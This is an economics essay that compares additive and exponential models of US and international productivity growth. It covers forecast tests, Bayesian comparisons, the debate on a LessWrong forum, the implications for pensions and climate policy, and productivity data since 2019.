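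In the spring 2026 issue of the International Productivity Monitor, Martin Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto review whether generative AI can raise growth lastingly. They argue that most innovations raise growth only until everyone who can use them has adopted them. A general-purpose technology has a longer effect because it keeps improving and prompts further inventions. An "invention in the method of invention", such as the microscope, also has a longer effect because it makes research more efficient. They find suggestive evidence that generative AI is both, and expect a noteworthy rise in labour productivity, though they consider a wide range of sizes and timings plausible.

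They caution that the productivity surge from computing came some fifty years after the basic inventions of the 1940s, so a real break in the increment could still come late in a 40-year forecast. They also caution that past growth already includes the effects of computers, the internet and earlier machine learning. If those effects are fading, generative AI has to replace them before it can raise the increment.

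Productivity statistics do not yet show whether AI has caused a break in growth. Syverson (2026) says AI is plausibly the newest general-purpose technology but that its economy-wide effect is not yet certain. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports a more confident view, based on a doubling of US productivity growth in 2025. One year is weak evidence of a break. Annual US TFP growth averaged 1.4% between 1947 and 2019 with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so years at double the average are not rare. Several consecutive years near 3.3% would be much stronger evidence.

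AI could also change the growth rule. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI performs research. Better technology in one field raises research productivity in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these two feedbacks together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere cause the model's output to become infinite (a singularity) within six years.

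Chad Jones's formula, Ȧ = A^φ × R, illustrates the argument simply. Suppose AI systems do the research, and research effort R rises in proportion to A^k as technology, A, improves. The yearly gain in A is then proportional to A^(φ+k). Even if φ is 0, the value for additive growth, growth is exponential if k is 1 and explosive if k is greater than 1. If φ is −2.3, as the postwar rise in research effort might suggest, k would have to exceed 3.3 for growth to be explosive.

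Historical TFP data cannot rule out explosive growth from automated research, because people did the research throughout the period they cover. Nor does the simulation show that the feedbacks are strong enough to produce it in the actual economy. Davidson and co-authors find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, so the disagreement depends on how quickly AI can take over the remaining research tasks. A forecast to 2060 needs a separate scenario for explosive growth, because no plausible value of b can represent it.

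### Pensions, climate policy and official projections

Philippon names pensions and climate policy among the uses of long-run growth forecasts. When growth is slower, wages rise less, and so do the contributions that finance many public pensions. If hours worked and the contribution rate stayed constant, contribution revenue in 2060 would be 22% lower under the additive forecast than under the exponential one. Promised benefits would also be lower if they rose with wages, but not if the government had fixed them in advance.

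Slower growth also lowers the interest rate at which a pension fund or government discounts future payments. With the values used earlier for real interest rates (impatience ρ of 1% and γ of 2), a fixed payment of $100 in 2060 is worth $27 in 2020 under the additive forecast and $16 under the exponential one. For assets whose payments grow with the economy, such as shares, slower growth reduces the payments, but the lower interest rate raises the present value of each dollar paid. The two effects cancel if γ is 1, which is why Philippon says the outcome depends on preferences.

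The difference is larger for climate policy because the horizon is longer. On the same assumptions, preventing $100 of damage in 2100 is worth $8.90 in 2020 under the additive forecast and $2.60 under the exponential one. If damage is a fixed share of output, there is less damage to prevent under the additive forecast because output is smaller, and the additive value is only about 1.9 times the exponential one. Jones and colleagues conclude that climate policy should give more weight to the future, since later generations "will not be much richer than the current one". That phrase understates the growth in Philippon's own forecast, in which output per person more than doubles by 2100.

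Official projections in the United States have generally assumed a constant percentage growth rate. Jones and colleagues collected the projections made up to 2022 by the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president. In 1970 the council projected that output per hour would grow by 2.8% a year indefinitely, and in 1971 it projected 3%. Since 1992 its reports have given a single annual rate for the whole projection period, which has been eleven years since 2010.

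Additive and exponential growth give similar forecasts over eleven years. If TFP growth starts at 0.9%, output per hour rises by about 15% under the additive rule and 16% under the exponential one. But extending the same constant rate to 2100 puts output 30% above the additive forecast. To convert a constant-rate projection to the additive rule, a forecaster can replace the current TFP growth rate g with g/(1+gτ) for growth τ years later. A rate of 0.9% in 2020 then falls to 0.66% in 2060. Multiplying by 1/(1−α) gives the growth of output per hour, which falls from 1.35% to about 1%.

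## How to test the additive forecast against its rivals

Additive and exponential trends can fit the same past almost equally well. Starting from a TFP level of 1 and a growth rate of g, the additive path reaches 1 + gt after t years. The exponential path reaches e^(gt), or roughly 1 + gt + (gt)²/2, so the gap between them is about (gt)²/2. At 2% growth, the gap is 0.5% of the starting level after five years and 2% after ten, and ordinary fluctuations can easily hide it. Fitting each model's starting level and trend to the data brings the curves closer still. Philippon found that both models fit the years 1947–1983 equally well, and that in-sample fit was little help in choosing between them even with 130 years of data on GDP per person. He therefore judges them by out-of-sample forecasts, meaning forecasts of data not used to fit them.

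Jones and colleagues give a rule for how long such a test must run. If measured TFP contains random errors with standard deviation σ, the two forecasts are n standard deviations apart once:

t ≥ √(2nσ) / g

With n = 2, σ = 1% and growth of 2%, that takes 10 years. At 0.85%, roughly the rate additive growth implies for the United States today, it takes about 24 years.

The rule is optimistic because it assumes that the forecaster knows the trend and that TFP returns to it after every disturbance. In the models that Jones and colleagues estimate, each shock shifts the level of TFP permanently. With permanent shocks of 1.2% a year, the same calculation gives about 22 years at 2% growth and 67 years at 0.85%.

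### Split-sample and rolling forecasts

For his simplest test, Philippon imagines two forecasters in 1983 with data going back to 1947. George fits an exponential trend, Daniela fits a straight line, and both predict TFP for 1984–2019. Daniela's forecast stays close to actual TFP, apart from some medium-term deviations, while George's is too high. The additive model also predicts output per hour well. Philippon fits the exponential model directly to output per hour, so that errors in its TFP and capital forecasts don't carry over, but its forecast is still too high.

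George is a weak rival, though, because his growth rate averages the fast years before 1973 with the slow ones after, and he never revises it in 36 years. A single split also provides little independent evidence, since a forecast that is too high in 1995 will probably be too high in 1996.

Rolling forecasts are fairer because both models update their trends every year. Philippon gives the newest observation a weight of 5%, forecasts TFP 10 and 20 years ahead, and divides each error by average TFP in the sample. The table shows the root mean square errors (RMSE), a measure of typical error that counts large misses more heavily.

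| US sample | Horizon | Additive | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–2019 | 10 years | .086 | .107 |
| 1890–2019 | 20 years | .145 | .209 |
| 1947–2019 | 10 years | .047 | .064 |
| 1947–2019 | 20 years | .069 | .112 |

In the long sample, the exponential model's forecast errors are 24% larger than the additive model's at 10 years and 44% larger at 20. The additive model also forecasts better when the newest observation gets a weight of 10%, and when errors are measured in percentages instead of levels.

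Philippon attributes the exponential model's errors to its extrapolating fast growth after a run of good years, when that growth does not continue. At ten years, most of the error comes from using an outdated growth rate, and little comes from compounding. On his postwar additive path, TFP growth in 1987 is 1.24%, but a running average with a 5% weight would still be about 1.6%. Compounding 1.6% for ten years raises TFP by 17%, against 12.4% on the additive path. Compounding the correct 1.24% would raise it by 13.1%. An exponential forecaster who knew the current growth rate would therefore do nearly as well as an additive one over a decade, although noisy data make that rate hard to know.

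### Could the additive model have won by chance?

The postwar data contain only seven separate decades, so the additive model could win by luck. In the 2023 version, Philippon simulated 5,000 histories of 73 years in which growth was exponential, with an average rate of 1.36% and a standard deviation of 1.22 points. He then ran the ten-year forecasting test on each.

The exponential model usually forecast better, with a median RMSE advantage of 0.65 percentage points, but the additive model did slightly better in about a quarter of the runs. The additive model's advantage exceeded 1.5 points, about its margin in the actual data, in only 98 runs, or 2%. All 98 were among the 2,495 runs in which growth was slower in the second half than in the first, so the rate among those runs was 4%.

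These percentages depend on some favourable choices. The actual margin is 1.64 points in Philippon's main version of the test but only 1.15 to 1.38 in his three alternatives, and simulated wins by these smaller margins are more common. Five percent of all runs reach a margin of 1.06 points, but that could be as many as 10% of the runs with a slowdown. Philippon also capped extreme growth rates before measuring their volatility, which makes the simulated histories less volatile and chance wins rarer.

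Philippon also counts any fall in average growth as a slowdown, however small. On his fitted postwar path, growth falls by about 0.7 percentage points between the two halves of the period. That is more than twice the standard deviation of such changes in the simulation, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the simulation does not rule out exponential growth whose rate really did decline, so a proper test has to let that rate change.

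### The Bayesian comparison

Jones and colleagues do this with US data for 1890–2022, leaving out 1942–1946. Their comparison has five steps.

1. Let both trends drift. The additive model's increment and the exponential model's growth rate each change by a small random amount every year, and TFP itself receives a separate shock.
2. Estimate the trends as a forecaster would have at the time. The full sample determines only the typical size of the shocks. A statistical filter then estimates each year's trend from data up to that year.
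3. Forecast TFP ten years ahead as a probability distribution. Each model's log predictive score is the logarithm of the probability density that it gave to the TFP level that actually occurred. A model loses points for being wrong and also for being needlessly vague.
4. Add up the scores and subtract the exponential total from the additive total. Call the difference D.
5. Convert D into a probability for the additive model, starting from a prior of 10%:

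w = 0.1 e^(γD) / (0.1 e^(γD) + 0.9)

The damping factor γ is 0.25. Ordinary Bayesian updating sets it to 1, which can make the probabilities swing wildly when neither model is exactly true. A lead of D = 3, which can easily arise by luck, would raise the additive model's probability from 10% to 69% without damping, but only to 19% with it. With damping, the probability reaches 50% at a lead of about 9 and 95% at about 21.

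The probability stays near 10% until about the 1970s. Slow growth before the First World War made the two paths hard to tell apart, and neither model predicted the jump in the increment during the 1930s. The probability then climbs towards 100%, dips briefly in the 2000s after the burst of growth around the turn of the century, and ends near 100%. The result also holds with forecast horizons of 5 and 15 years, and when the exponential model is given two breaks in its trend and the additive model only one.

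A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 shares nine years with one made in 1991 for 2001, so adding their scores counts much of the same evidence more than once. A damping factor of 0.1 would treat ten overlapping forecasts as roughly one, and even a lead of 30 would then give the leading model only 69%. In 2023, however, Philippon calculated the joint probability of the overlapping forecasts, and the additive model still won decisively at every horizon longer than one year.

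Comparing only the central forecasts gives a similar result. At a ten-year horizon, Jones and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.068 for the additive model and 0.158 for the exponential one. The root mean squared errors are 0.26 and 0.40, in units where TFP in 1890 equals 1.

The method also helps explain why economists adopted the exponential model. Robert Solow's TFP series, published in 1957, covered 1909 to 1949. With those years alone, the probabilities barely move from their starting values because the break around 1930 looks much like the upward curve of exponential growth. Jones and colleagues conclude that Solow's choice was reasonable at the time.

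The break also explains why Jones and colleagues call US growth "conditionally additive" in their July 2026 abstract. They mean only that, given the current trend, the expected next increment does not rise merely because TFP has risen. The trend itself can change, as it did in the 1930s, so conditionally additive TFP need not follow one straight line over the whole period.

### Tests in other countries

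Jones and colleagues repeat the comparison for 23 countries from 1950 to 2022. In the median country, the additive model does better from the late 1970s. The additive model's ten-year RMSE is typically 56% of the exponential model's, and in 22 of the countries the ratio ranges from 26% (New Zealand) to 81% (Japan).

The February draft is inconsistent about which country is the exception. In the text, it is Ireland, where GDP is a poor guide to national income. But in the table of forecast errors, Ireland has a ratio of 0.58, which clearly favors the additive model, and Greece has a ratio of 1.59. The two countries are next to each other in the table, so their figures may have been swapped. The July abstract lists no exceptions. In 2023, Philippon found that the additive model had smaller forecast errors in all 23 countries, but that both models fitted Ireland poorly.

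Many of the 23 countries shared a postwar boom and a later slowdown, so they are not independent tests. The additive forecast can also beat its rivals even when additive growth does not describe a country well. In the euro area, for example, the increment fell by more than half after 1990, so forecasts that assumed a constant increment would also have been too high, but exponential forecasts were worse.

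Fast-growing Asian economies provide a sharper test because the two models' paths separate sooner. Taiwan's TFP rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017. If it had followed a straight line between those two levels, growth would have started at about 6.5% a year and ended at 1.3%. Taiwan's actual path is close to linear. Jones and colleagues find growing support for the additive model in both Taiwan and Korea, even during their "miracle" years. China's results are inconclusive. Its TFP stagnated until about 1980, then rose strongly and accelerated somewhat between 2000 and 2010. Such a break, like the one in the United States around 1930, makes the models hard to tell apart.

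### What professional forecasters expect

Professional forecasters have a reason to be accurate, whichever growth theory they learned, so Jones and colleagues test which model better predicts their forecasts. They take the ten-year forecasts of output per hour that the Survey of Professional Forecasters collected between 1992 and 2022, along with the projections of the Council of Economic Advisers. They convert these into TFP forecasts and score each model by the probability it assigned to those forecasts.

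The probability of the additive model approaches 1 for the survey. It also comes close to 1 for the council, but falls after the projections published in 2017–2021, which were more optimistic than both the additive model and the survey. Where the additive model and the survey disagreed, the additive model was closer to actual TFP, especially between 2010 and 2020.

The accuracy result is useful to a forecaster, but the other results are weak evidence about whether professionals think additively. Survey respondents give one average growth rate for the next ten years, which doesn't show whether they expect the rate to fall during the decade. Additive and compound growth also produce similar totals over ten years, so a forecaster who compounds a modest rate would give much the same answer as one who expects additive growth.

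### Does the additive model win because of its errors?

*Report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong written a few weeks after Philippon's first version appeared, argues that the additive model's success comes mostly from how it treats random shocks. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed data under one model divided by their probability under the other. For US data since 1954, the post reports a ratio of about 50 in favour of the additive model.

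But the two models make different assumptions about volatility. The additive model assumes shocks of constant absolute size, which shrink in percentage terms as TFP rises. The simple exponential model assumes constant percentage shocks, but percentage volatility has declined. In the post, letting volatility drift over time in both models lowers the ratio to 1.56. Starting from a 10% prior, a ratio of 50 would raise the probability of additive growth to 85%, while 1.56 raises it only to 15%.

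Philippon counts the same decline as a success for additive growth. The standard deviation of US growth rates fell from 4.9% before the Second World War to 1.5% after it, while that of the increments hardly changed (0.13 to 0.11). This supports his model if measured growth became steadier because TFP shocks have a constant absolute size, but not if the cause was better policy or better statistics.

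The post also compares the models on British income per person back to the 1200s, allowing three breaks in each, and finds a ratio of 3,742 in favour of exponential growth. Its author cautions that a ratio this large is more likely to come from a failed optimisation or a mistake in the code, and calls income data a dubious substitute for TFP. A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear* repeats the conclusion that exponentials look better over longer periods but leaves out the warning.

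Later tests largely answer the objection about volatility. Jones and colleagues let the size of the shocks change at three dates in both models, and the probability of the additive model still ended near 1. Philippon's 2023 test gave both models shocks of constant absolute size, which removed the additive model's advantage on volatility, and its forecasts were still more accurate at horizons longer than one year.

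At one year, however, the result of that test depended on the prior. The one-year result matters because the LessWrong post also uses one-year changes, and multiplying the one-year probabilities together gives the ordinary likelihood of the whole series. The evidence for additive growth is weak by that standard but strong when judged by ten-year forecasts. Someone forecasting decades ahead has good reason to prefer the ten-year standard, because both models are approximations and an error too small to notice in one year can become large over ten.

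### Growth between additive and exponential

A commenter on the LessWrong post asks why a straight line should be the only alternative to an exponential curve. Jones and colleagues claim to reject the strong upward curve of exponential growth, but concede that "obviously there are models with weaker convexity that we could not reject".

One such model makes the yearly gain in TFP proportional to the square root of its level, which is halfway between the two rules (φ = 0.5 in Chad Jones's formula). If growth starts at 0.9% in 2020, output per hour would reach 1.64 times its 2020 level in 2060, compared with 1.59 under the additive rule and 1.71 under the exponential one. By 2100 it would reach 2.5 times that level, compared with 2.3 under the additive rule and 2.9 under the exponential one. This model curves away from the straight line half as fast as the exponential one, so the waiting time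 in the simple rule rises from 24 years to 33. The tests therefore support falling percentage growth more firmly than they support a constant yearly gain.

### The record since 2019

Official data now cover the first six years of Philippon's 2020 forecasts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that TFP in private nonfarm business grew by 1.0% a year in 2019–25, up from 0.6% in 2007–19. This series excludes gains from education, which Philippon includes in TFP. Changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce raised labour input by 0.5% a year. Adding this back, weighted by a labour share of two thirds, brings TFP growth to about 1.3% a year.

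| 2019–25 | Growth per year | Total rise |
|---|---|---|
| Additive forecast | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| Exponential forecast | 1.2% | 7.4% |
| Measured, with workforce changes added back | about 1.3% | about 8% |

TFP has so far been closer to the exponential forecast, but the difference is well within normal variation. Random shocks of 1.2% a year would typically move a six-year total by about 3 points in either direction, and these six years include the pandemic. According to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, TFP rose 3.9% in 2021, fell 1.1% in 2022, and grew 1.6%, 1.5% and 0.8% in the next three years. There is no sign yet of a lasting jump like that of the 1930s.

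Recent figures also change after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) raised the 2024 growth figure for the slightly broader private business sector from 1.3% to 1.5%, and the March 2026 release raised it to 1.6%. That revision is as large as the gap between the two forecasts' annual growth rates.

The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* shows business TFP growing by 1.1% over the four quarters to mid-2026, but falling by 0.4% after adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. The bank's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) reports stronger growth in output per hour, at 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% in 2005–2022. It attributes part of the gain to investment and more intensive use of workers and machines.

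None of these figures can yet show whether growth is additive or exponential. If both forecasts had started with annual growth of 0.85% in 2019, they would differ by only 0.13% of TFP after six years. By the simple rule, the data could separate them in about 2043. If shocks to TFP are permanent, it would take until about 2086.
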